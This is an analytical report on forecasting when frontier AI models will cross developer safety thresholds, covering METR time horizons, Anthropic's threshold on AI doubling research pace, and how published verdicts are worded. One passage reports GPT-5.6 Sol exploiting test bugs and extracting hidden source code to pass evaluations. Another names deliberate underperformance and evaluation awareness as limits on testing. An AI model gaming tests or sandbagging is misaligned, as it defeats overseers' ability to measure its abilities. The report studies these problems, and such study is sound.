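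AISI says this evidence does not show when models will reach any particular capability threshold, or how they would perform against defended systems. AISI also tested models on two simulated attacks against small company networks, where the attacker was already inside and there were no active defenders. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed both attacks, succeeding at the harder one in 3 of 10 attempts. The version AISI tested earlier had not completed both. A model can therefore get closer to a threshold without a new release, and a trend plotted by release date would miss this.

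### Estimated dates under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to make such forecasts. They must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. METR's (2025) template for such frameworks has a section for these estimates, called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

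This comes closer than any of the company policies to requiring a distance estimate with a unit and an uncertainty. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published such an estimate. The nearest public example is METR's projection of 13 hours 25 minutes, but METR is an outside tester, and it projected the level for a given date rather than the date when a given level would be reached.

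### Jumps and changes of slope

METR said its projection would not hold if there were a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power. A sudden jump brings the crossing date forward by the time the trend would have taken to make the same gain. For example, a model that improves the horizon fourfold at once makes two doublings, which would take eight months at the fast pace.

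Whether such a jump happened in 2026 is disputed. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of its trends, but it couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that the latest models were in line with long-term trends. It cited a largely correct forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. But a jump is hard to detect on a test with a maximum score of 100%. A model with nearly three times the predicted odds of success would have scored 95%, only eight points above the forecast.

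Changes in slope are harder to detect, because estimates based on a few models vary widely. OpenAI's horizon grew between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at a rate that would double it in 14 months, while Anthropic's grew between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at a rate that would double it in two. Only a longer series can separate a real change from noise, and by then the change is months old. Greenblatt's figures suggest that the doubling time has gradually shortened, from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Other measures also suggest a speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast on one capability index since October 2025.

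The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, so the shape of a trend may come from the measure itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data from 26 models and 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. This supports a forecast that starts from GPT-5's two hours, but a doubling time fitted to models still passing through the easy range would be too short.

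### When the test runs out of hard tasks

Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the central estimate implies that the trend will reach 40 hours seven months after the test. The lower bound implies nearly a year after the test, and the upper bound implies that the trend passed 40 hours three months before it.

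METR's tests had too few long tasks to give better estimates. In January 2026, they included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those (METR, 2026). As models began to pass nearly all the tasks, the details of the analysis mattered more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At the fast pace, a 20% reduction delays the projected crossing date by about 1.3 months.

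Human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for this, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the fast pace.

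For a model four doublings from the threshold, the doubling time matters more than the starting point, because shortening it from seven months to four moves the crossing date a year earlier. For a model one doubling away, the same change moves the date by only three months, and a five-month error in the starting point is longer than the four months the model would take to reach the threshold at the faster rate. Trend forecasts are therefore least useful close to the threshold, when a developer most needs to know how long it has.

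Cheating makes the starting point even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating attempts as successes had raised the horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

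METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks, so the measured trend can extend further. But timing people on such tasks is expensive, and METR has to estimate many of the times.

### From a general trend to a particular danger

A horizon for software tasks is reasonable evidence about hacking, which uses many of the same skills. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software was doubling every 4.2 months, close to its own figure for cybersecurity. CSIS says cyber abilities have improved faster than others because hacking takes place entirely on computers and because developers train models most heavily on skills whose results are easy to check.

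Neither reason applies to laboratory work. The research organisation Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated similarly on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some dangerous skill is a hundredth as long as the one for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind. Even if both grow at the fast pace, the horizon for the dangerous skill will reach any given level more than two years later.

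Even in software, performance on real work can be far behind performance on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80% success, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

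The gap is probably smaller than these ratios suggest. If more than a fifth of the tasks that employees give a model are impossible or badly described, no model can succeed on 80% of them. But there is other evidence of a gap. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on Epoch's own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Models could therefore reach a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks well before they cause the tenfold acceleration of research that METR was worried about.

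Forecasters don't even have a suitable scale for biology. They could convert VCT scores to odds and estimate the month when a model will reach 90%, but that would not be an estimate of when a model will reach CB-2, because no VCT score corresponds to that threshold.

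## Anthropic's test of whether AI has doubled the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has a usable scale because it contains a number. Under the policy in force since 8 July 2026, a model can reach the threshold if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. An evaluator who finds that progress is 1.7 times as fast as before can therefore say how far short of the threshold it is. Nobody can do that for a threshold worded as "significantly help". Anthropic and METR both made such estimates in 2026, and the results were so close to 2 that the argument shifted from the measurement to the other words in the threshold.

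As written, the threshold covers any field in which fast progress could disrupt international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. Anthropic tests only AI research for now, because models are probably strongest there and the field is easier to assess. The company also worries that faster AI research could very quickly lead to all the other dangers in its policy.

### What the wording requires

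Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. All the published estimates concern the second case, which has several conditions.

| Wording | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "observe or expect" | Evidence of a doubling, or a forecast of one | How soon the expected doubling must come |
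| "double the rate of progress" in "AI aggregate capabilities" | As much progress in one year as in two years at the old pace | How to combine different abilities, and whether other companies' progress counts |
| "the rate we'd expect" | A doubling of the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI | How to estimate a pace that nobody can observe |
| "the fastest rate of extended progress" | A doubling of the best pace seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI | When AI's help became significant |
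| "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation | A believable case that automated research, and not just extra staff or computing power, explains much of it | How large a share, and how believable |
| "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" | A reason to expect the trend to continue and strengthen | How likely |

The new pace has to be double both baselines, which means double the higher one. Growth compounds, so doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, a 9-fold yearly gain in effective compute becomes 81-fold. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the old pace (log 18 ÷ log 9).

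The acceleration case covers the possibility that AI greatly speeds up research before it replaces anyone, a possibility METR found missing from Anthropic's February assessment. The growth rate that counts as a doubled pace depends on the earlier rate. An outside commentary gave a figure of 35-fold yearly growth for the company's 2024 policy, and doubling that pace would mean a gain of about 1,200-fold a year (35 × 35).

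### Turning benchmark scores into a pace

To measure the pace of progress, an evaluator needs a single number for how capable each model is. An *aggregate capability index* provides one by combining results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps an internal version called the AECI. In a common form of such an index, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

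1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A statistical program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores together. Models don't have to take the same tests, because benchmarks that several models share link the rest. The index can therefore keep rising after any one benchmark saturates, provided that harder ones replace it.

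A single model's score on the index is quite uncertain. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. If the index rises 15 points a year, that range covers about seven months of progress. An evaluator has to fit a line through many models' scores to get a usable rate of progress.

The evaluator then picks a date, the break point, and fits one line to the models before it and another to the models after it. The acceleration is the second slope divided by the first. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, the recent trend on METR's graph of the AECI is about 29 points a year. An acceleration of 1.9 implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year. If 15 points correspond to the 9-fold gain in Anthropic's example, 29 points correspond to a gain of about 70-fold, short of the 81-fold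 needed for a doubling.

That conversion assumes every point on the index represents the same multiple of effective compute. The true acceleration is larger than the ratio of the slopes if points are harder to gain at the top of the scale, and smaller if they are easier to gain there.

The slopes also depend on where the break is placed. With a break at Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview two months later raised the slope from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of about 4.3. Most of that increase came from one strong model soon after the break. In its own work, Epoch AI guards against this by using a statistical criterion to choose the break, or to choose a single straight line if a break doesn't improve the fit enough.

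A sudden jump can look like a faster trend. dprkay refitted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. If the earlier slope was 15 points a year, the new one adds about 24.5 points a year, so a jump of 4.5 points would bring the past year's total to the same 29. The next year's gain would then be about 24.5 points, rather than the 29 expected from a faster trend alone. dprkay accepts that METR's assessment rules out a jump with no change of slope.

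Even with an agreed break point, the ratio of the two slopes is only a rough estimate. Suppose the earlier slope is 15 with a standard error of 1, and the later slope, which is based on fewer models, is 29 with a standard error of 5. The ratio is then 1.93, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 2.6 and a 43% chance that the true value is above 2. These standard errors are invented, but a year of data from one company is too little to make them very small.

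The method is also slow to detect a change. If the pace doubles on 1 January, the average pace over the previous 12 months will be 1.5 times the old pace in July and will not reach twice the old pace until the following January. The words "or expect" in the threshold let Anthropic act sooner, if it is willing to rely on a forecast.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, assessed the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the current policy took effect. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research "low" but with less conviction, partly because models had saturated its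 best task-based tests.

With those tests saturated, Anthropic's conclusion depended more on its estimate of the speed-up. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR later read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated one leading indicator itself from the private figures and got 1.97.

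In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 is a 76-fold yearly gain and an acceleration of 2 is an 81-fold one. No capability index can reliably distinguish the two. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible as a best guess, particularly as Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high. But readers of the public version could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or just below 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

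The public sentence may also describe something slightly different from the threshold. According to Benzinga, Anthropic compares the speed of its research with how fast it would go without AI. The threshold also compares progress in capabilities with a past rate, and the policy warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. A developer could therefore be below 2 on one measure and above it on the other.

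In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. These judgements are compatible because a doubled pace is a reason to expect more dangerous models soon, but doesn't make the present ones able to cause a catastrophe.

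### METR's assessment of the pace in October

METR published a second document on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team had spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The data covered training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of its speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

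The main public figure comes from the AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that the estimate in an earlier Anthropic system card, for a Haiku model, was about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. From public models alone, someone could still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

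Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Yearly gain, if the old pace was 9-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 | At least 27-fold |
| One indicator from Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 | 76-fold |
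| METR, from the AECI | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it | About 81-fold; 17-fold to 729-fold |

The last row is based on more than the index. Brinsa describes it as the view of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. It applies only to "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and easily checked answers. Progress on messier work could be slower. A threshold about "aggregate capabilities" presumably includes both kinds of work, so it is unclear whether a doubling on well-specified tasks is enough to meet it.

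Outsiders can check the reasoning behind the 1.9, but they also have to take the step from 1.9 to "about 2" on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

### Which baseline to use

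METR's comparison period ran from about March 2024 to October 2025. The threshold is based on the fastest extended pace, which may not be the average of that period. Suppose the index rose 15 points a year over the whole period but 18 points a year during its best three generations. A current pace of 29 points a year would be 1.93 times the average but only 1.6 times the best pace, and Anthropic would need to double the best pace, to 36 points a year, to reach the threshold. Three generations of models can arrive within a year or so, which leaves room to choose a stretch that raises or lowers the ratio.

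The estimate could also be too low. Both baselines are supposed to describe progress without significant help from AI, but Anthropic's staff were already using its models in 2025. If that help had raised the earlier pace by 10%, the pace without it would have been 13.6 points a year, and 29 points a year would be 2.1 times as fast. Even this small correction would raise the estimate above 2, and nobody has measured its size precisely.

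The policy refers to "the pace of AI progress" without specifying whose. If it means the industry's, METR's figure of 1.4 for a wider set of companies is well below the threshold, but if it means Anthropic's, the pace is almost at the threshold. The danger that Anthropic describes doesn't clearly favour either reading, because one company moving twice as fast could develop hazardous abilities long before its rivals, while a doubling across the industry would affect many more models.

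### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Another possible explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic used more computing power. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. In the policy's example, compute would have to grow 27-fold a year instead of 3-fold to double the pace by itself, with algorithms still improving at their old rate. A change that large would be easy to see in the company's records.

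METR tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. EconoTimes notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. The 80% is therefore the hardest of the main figures to check.

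Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result if the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have made progress 1.8 times as fast, or 1.74 times (2^0.8) if the causes multiply. The policy requires the whole acceleration to reach 2, and it has to be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of it. An 80% share would easily meet the second condition, and so would a share of half on most readings of "substantially". The threshold would still be some way off if AI had to double the pace by itself, but the policy doesn't require that.

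Cotra offers a way to check whether AI could have had so large an effect. Progress in capabilities comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to speed up by more than the total does. Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power of their own, so the researchers have to speed up by more still. With s as the share of progress that comes from algorithms, L as the factor by which AI speeds up researchers, and w as the weight of their work relative to experiments, the overall acceleration is

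1 + s(L^w − 1)

If s and w are both one half, doubling the pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast and researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and estimates that researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so researchers have to keep speeding up to hold the new pace. Accounting for this brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

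Cotra compares a speed-up of 10 in this sense to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is worth more than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 from the company's internal models. This is roughly what the calculation requires: with s and w at one half, a speed-up of 12 gives an overall acceleration of 2.2, before any allowance for discoveries getting harder. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same speed-up gives only 1.6 if researchers' work has a weight of one third. Cotra also calls the estimate of 10 very uncertain, and Lifland and colleagues caution that the self-reports may be too optimistic. In the February survey, the median member of staff reported a doubling of productivity. If the answers are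 comparable, either the tools improved enormously in eight months or staff changed how they estimate.

The amount of code merged provides a partial check that doesn't depend on opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several economic models. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Under Cotra's formula with equal weights, doubling researchers' output speeds up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, so Kwa's result is compatible with a doubled pace of progress but doesn't establish it.

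### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

In the first week of November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies use these filings to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so Anthropic committed itself to little by writing "may". The wording is still a clear change from "not yet" in August, and it implies that Anthropic had not decided it had met the threshold.

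Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's best estimate was that progress had sped up by a factor of about 2, and automation was at least a plausible cause. In its own review, METR was more guarded about July, calling it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

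These positions are closer than they sound. If METR's overall judgement of about 2 is right, the chance that the pace has doubled is close to even. Someone who asks whether Anthropic has more likely than not crossed the threshold could then reasonably answer either way. If the question is only whether a crossing is plausible, the answer is yes, and it would also have been yes based on the estimate in Anthropic's private August report. More AECI data would narrow the range, but if the true value is near 2, it could take years to show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

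The policy doesn't settle which standard applies. It uses "plausible" for the cause of a doubling, but the test for the doubling itself is only whether Anthropic observes or expects one, and Anthropic makes the determination. Google's tracked level for stealth applies whenever Google "cannot rule out" the capability. Under a rule like that, a central estimate just below 2 would have put Anthropic over its threshold in August.

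The last condition, that the trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration, has received less attention. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's findings surprised professional forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland and colleagues had made forecasts less than three months earlier, and the most aggressive of these put the chance of an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times or more by November at under 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. That these forecasts were too low is some evidence that the acceleration is causing further acceleration, but it could also mean that the AECI exaggerates the change.

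Anthropic had not commented on METR's findings when Chan and Huamani reported them. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

If Anthropic formally found that AI had doubled the pace of progress, it would class the models as "highly capable" and would have to obtain an outside review of any Risk Report on them that it had significantly redacted. METR has already done much of this reviewing, though it was not required. At this threshold, Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for security problems and suspicious behaviour, and run ambitious research projects on defending its models against the best-resourced attackers. This work takes a long time, so waiting for proof that the pace has more than doubled would use up time that the early warning was meant to provide.

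Measuring the pace of progress may become harder. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming more difficult to measure. Measurement problems can distort an index without any obvious sign. If 3% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answers in the marking key, a perfect model scores 97%, and the index counts the missing points as a limit on the model's ability. Once models reach this kind of ceiling on enough benchmarks, the slope of the index flattens, and the estimated acceleration can fall below 2 even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

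## Why published assessments rarely state a distance

METR could calculate a figure of 1.97 for Anthropic because the threshold for automated research contains a number and METR saw the company's private data. For most other thresholds, developers publish a phrase instead of a number.

### The wording of verdicts

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the threshold that calls for them. The system card covered ten kinds of evaluation, including trials with people, virology questions with images, and attempts to evade DNA order screening. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the uplift described in the threshold. A developer can say this of any model with more than a negligible chance of having crossed the threshold. If Anthropic's limit for "negligible" was 5%, the statement would apply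 to a model with a 6% chance and to one with a 60% chance, and readers couldn't tell which was closer to Opus 4.

Anthropic had the evidence for a more exact assessment. In its planning trial, the uplift was about 10% below the limit Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company didn't combine this result with the other evidence into a single estimate.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents, reports that the model was better at cyberattacks than Gemini 3 Pro. Both models had reached the alert threshold, but the newer one "still does not reach the levels of uplift required" for the critical level. The verdict therefore stayed the same while the distance to the critical level shrank. Google doesn't publish either level as a score, so outsiders can't work out how much of the gap the improvement closed.

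*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the approach to safety for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October 2026. The full assessment is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google organised the report by threshold, and an assessment of this kind places a model in a band. For biological and other CBRN weapons, Google assessed Argon against the critical level and separately against the lower tracked level, which gives three bands: below the tracked level, between the two levels, and at or above the critical level. For cybersecurity, it assessed Argon against the critical level, which gives only two bands unless Google also reports the alert threshold, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

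Even the three biological bands are hard to interpret. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, points out that the two levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that Google doesn't explain the difference. Google also uses "significant" in its finding that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, which a reader could take to allow a speed-up of 10% or of 50%. When METR considered a similar question about Anthropic three weeks later, it gave a central figure and a range.

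"Could not rule out" and "does not reach" can both be true of the same model. Suppose the evidence gives a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that applies safeguards when that chance is above 5% will write that it could not rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, while one that applies them above 50% will write that the model does not reach it. Only the first developer will apply the safeguards, although the model is equally close to the threshold in both cases.

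Some verdicts mix capability with risk. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology before adding safeguards to the model, and rated the remaining risk with safeguards as "moderate or lower". Only the first phrase bears on the model's capability. OpenAI's verdicts don't mix the two, but they are just as short. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol does not, but the determination doesn't include the margin for either model.

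### No agreed scale, and tests that bound only one side

Developers can fairly reply that they have no scale for stating a distance. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has passed a threshold. Until a developer chooses a test, it has no cut-off score from which to measure a model's distance.

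Where a developer does choose a test, it can state a distance in points. One example is in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic uses a set of tasks called CoBench to test whether models can find the root causes of problems that its staff have already solved. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff, so Model 2 is about 22 points short.

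Other results for Model 2 show why a developer might hesitate to go further. Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher on CoBench than Claude Mythos 5, which had scored 50.3%, so it covered more than a third of the distance from there to 85%. On Anthropic's capability index, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. Someone who assumed that CoBench scores would keep rising by 12.5 points a month would forecast that a model could cover the remaining 22.2 points, and replace Anthropic's researchers, in less than two more months (22.2 ÷ 12.5 = 1.8). Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2, perhaps because Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't give it a wide range of general skills.

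CoBench scores are also distorted, because Anthropic removed the tasks that an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do reliably. Even on the remaining tasks, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5. The 22 points still have some use. The developer could report the distance on both scales and explain why they disagree, which would tell readers more than a phrase that hides the disagreement.

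A harder problem is that a capability test often gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, since a model that fails may have lacked good tools or held back. Google's biological assessment of Argon has a separate subsection on evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested) and deliberate underperformance.

But a developer can publish a one-sided bound, as METR did when it projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models. A developer could write that its model completes at least four of the six stages of a harmless exercise, and that it can't give an upper bound because all six stages together are easier than the real task. To give a probability as well, it would have to guess how much ability its tests missed, but it already makes that guess, without stating it, whenever it decides that a model is below a threshold.

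### Hazards, rivals and lawyers

Some test material is too dangerous to publish. An attacker could learn which steps a model can help with from a detailed list of the steps where it fails. But most of the danger is in the tasks, and the cut-offs can usually be published without them. Anthropic published a cut-off for each of the automated biological tests it ran on Claude Mythos 5.1. Knowing that one virology task has a cut-off of 0.80 doesn't help anyone plan an attack, and a distance in months or a probability would reveal even less.

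An outside specialist can examine evidence that has to stay secret and publish a conclusion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends this for Anthropic's verdict on chemical and biological risk, because the verdict rests largely on subjective evidence and Anthropic had become less confident in it. The reviewers want an independent assessor to see all the non-public data and ask Anthropic follow-up questions. They cite a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports as an example to follow.

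Commercial secrecy explains the missing distance better for some thresholds than for others. Anthropic expects to redact parts of its Risk Reports to protect, for example, its training methods and the organisations it works with. A competitor would value information about progress in automating AI research, since a large speed-up would show that Anthropic's approach works. Redactions in that area removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In biology, a competitor gains little from learning that a model is ten points below a cut-off. Even where the evidence is commercially sensitive, a rounded result reveals much less than the data behind it.

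A number can also be used against the company that publishes it. Suppose a developer states a 10% chance that its model has crossed a biological threshold and then releases it, and someone later uses the model in an attack. A court or a journalist will ask why the developer went ahead. Developers are unlikely to say that they withhold numbers for this reason, so the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold shows how a company writes when it wants to warn people without committing itself.

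Stating flatly that a model is below the threshold also carries legal and reputational risk, because the statement is false if the model has crossed. Suppose a developer assesses ten models, each with an independent 10% chance of having crossed, and describes every one as below the threshold. There is a 65% chance that at least one of those statements is false (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the developer had instead published a 10% probability for each model, one crossing among the ten would match its prediction. A careful lawyer might therefore prefer the probability, although a newspaper headline probably won't explain this reasoning.

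Developers also revise verdicts made in words, and the revisions are hard to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic changed its rating of one risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Neither term has a strict definition, so readers can't tell whether the company's estimate doubled or rose tenfold.

### Thresholds that move

A stated distance goes out of date when the threshold changes. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Many of the changes concerned other matters, but the company reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May. Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only a model that substitutes for scarce human expertise, and so leaves out other ways AI might help someone develop a new weapon.

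Mowshowitz expects that when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will keep rewording the threshold or finding another way to disregard the result. He also expects developers to act on a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If both predictions are right, the developer's view of the danger influences the decision more than the written threshold does. A developer that expects to reword a threshold has little reason to calculate a model's precise distance from the current wording.

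Rewording a threshold can be justified. Anthropic wrote that its old threshold for novel weapons, read literally, would have covered many existing models, and a threshold that harmless models cross triggers safeguards needlessly. Mowshowitz accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants developers to have much stronger reasons for doing it, particularly when a release is pending. The developer should sometimes keep a commitment that it now considers mistaken, even when this puts it at a real disadvantage.

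A developer could make such changes easier to judge by publishing the distance under both wordings. For example, it might report a 70% chance that the model has crossed the old threshold and a 10% chance that it has crossed the new one. Readers would then know that the change of wording had decided the outcome. If the figures were 12% and 10%, they would know that the change had made little difference.

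### Policies that ask for a yes or a no

The explanation that fits the most cases is that the policies mostly don't require developers to state how far a model is from a threshold. In the 12 company policies that METR examined, crossing a threshold triggers new mitigations, and the margin above or below it doesn't change what the developer must do. Google likewise describes its framework as a way to detect when models reach its capability levels.

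This would explain why verdicts are so brief even when a developer has a usable scale. But asking for a judgement of distance doesn't reliably produce a number. Anthropic could satisfy its former "sufficiently far" test with an argument in words. Its current recommendations for the industry ask developers to make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, which they could also do in words alone.

Time is another obstacle. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 Gemini cards dated between 19 February and 5 November 2026, about one every 16 days. The expert panel that SaferAI convened on ransomware required up to a month of part-time work from each member, so no company could repeat that exercise for every card. But one panel could set a cut-off for a whole series of models, and the staff who test each model could then calculate the distance in an afternoon.

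### What outside reviewers ask for

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects the main criticisms of company policies up to January 2025. The Future of Life Institute had given the policies low marks in its 2024 safety index. Other reviewers found the companies' thresholds too loosely defined to trigger safeguards reliably. One example was "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase in OpenAI's first framework that reasonable people could interpret differently.

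Pistillo also quotes a test from the British government, which recommended that companies define thresholds through specific observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. If a threshold passes this test, observers also know which observation is still missing, so they can state a distance. The wording "significantly help" fails the test. Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace of progress comes much closer to passing, though people with the same data can still choose different baselines.

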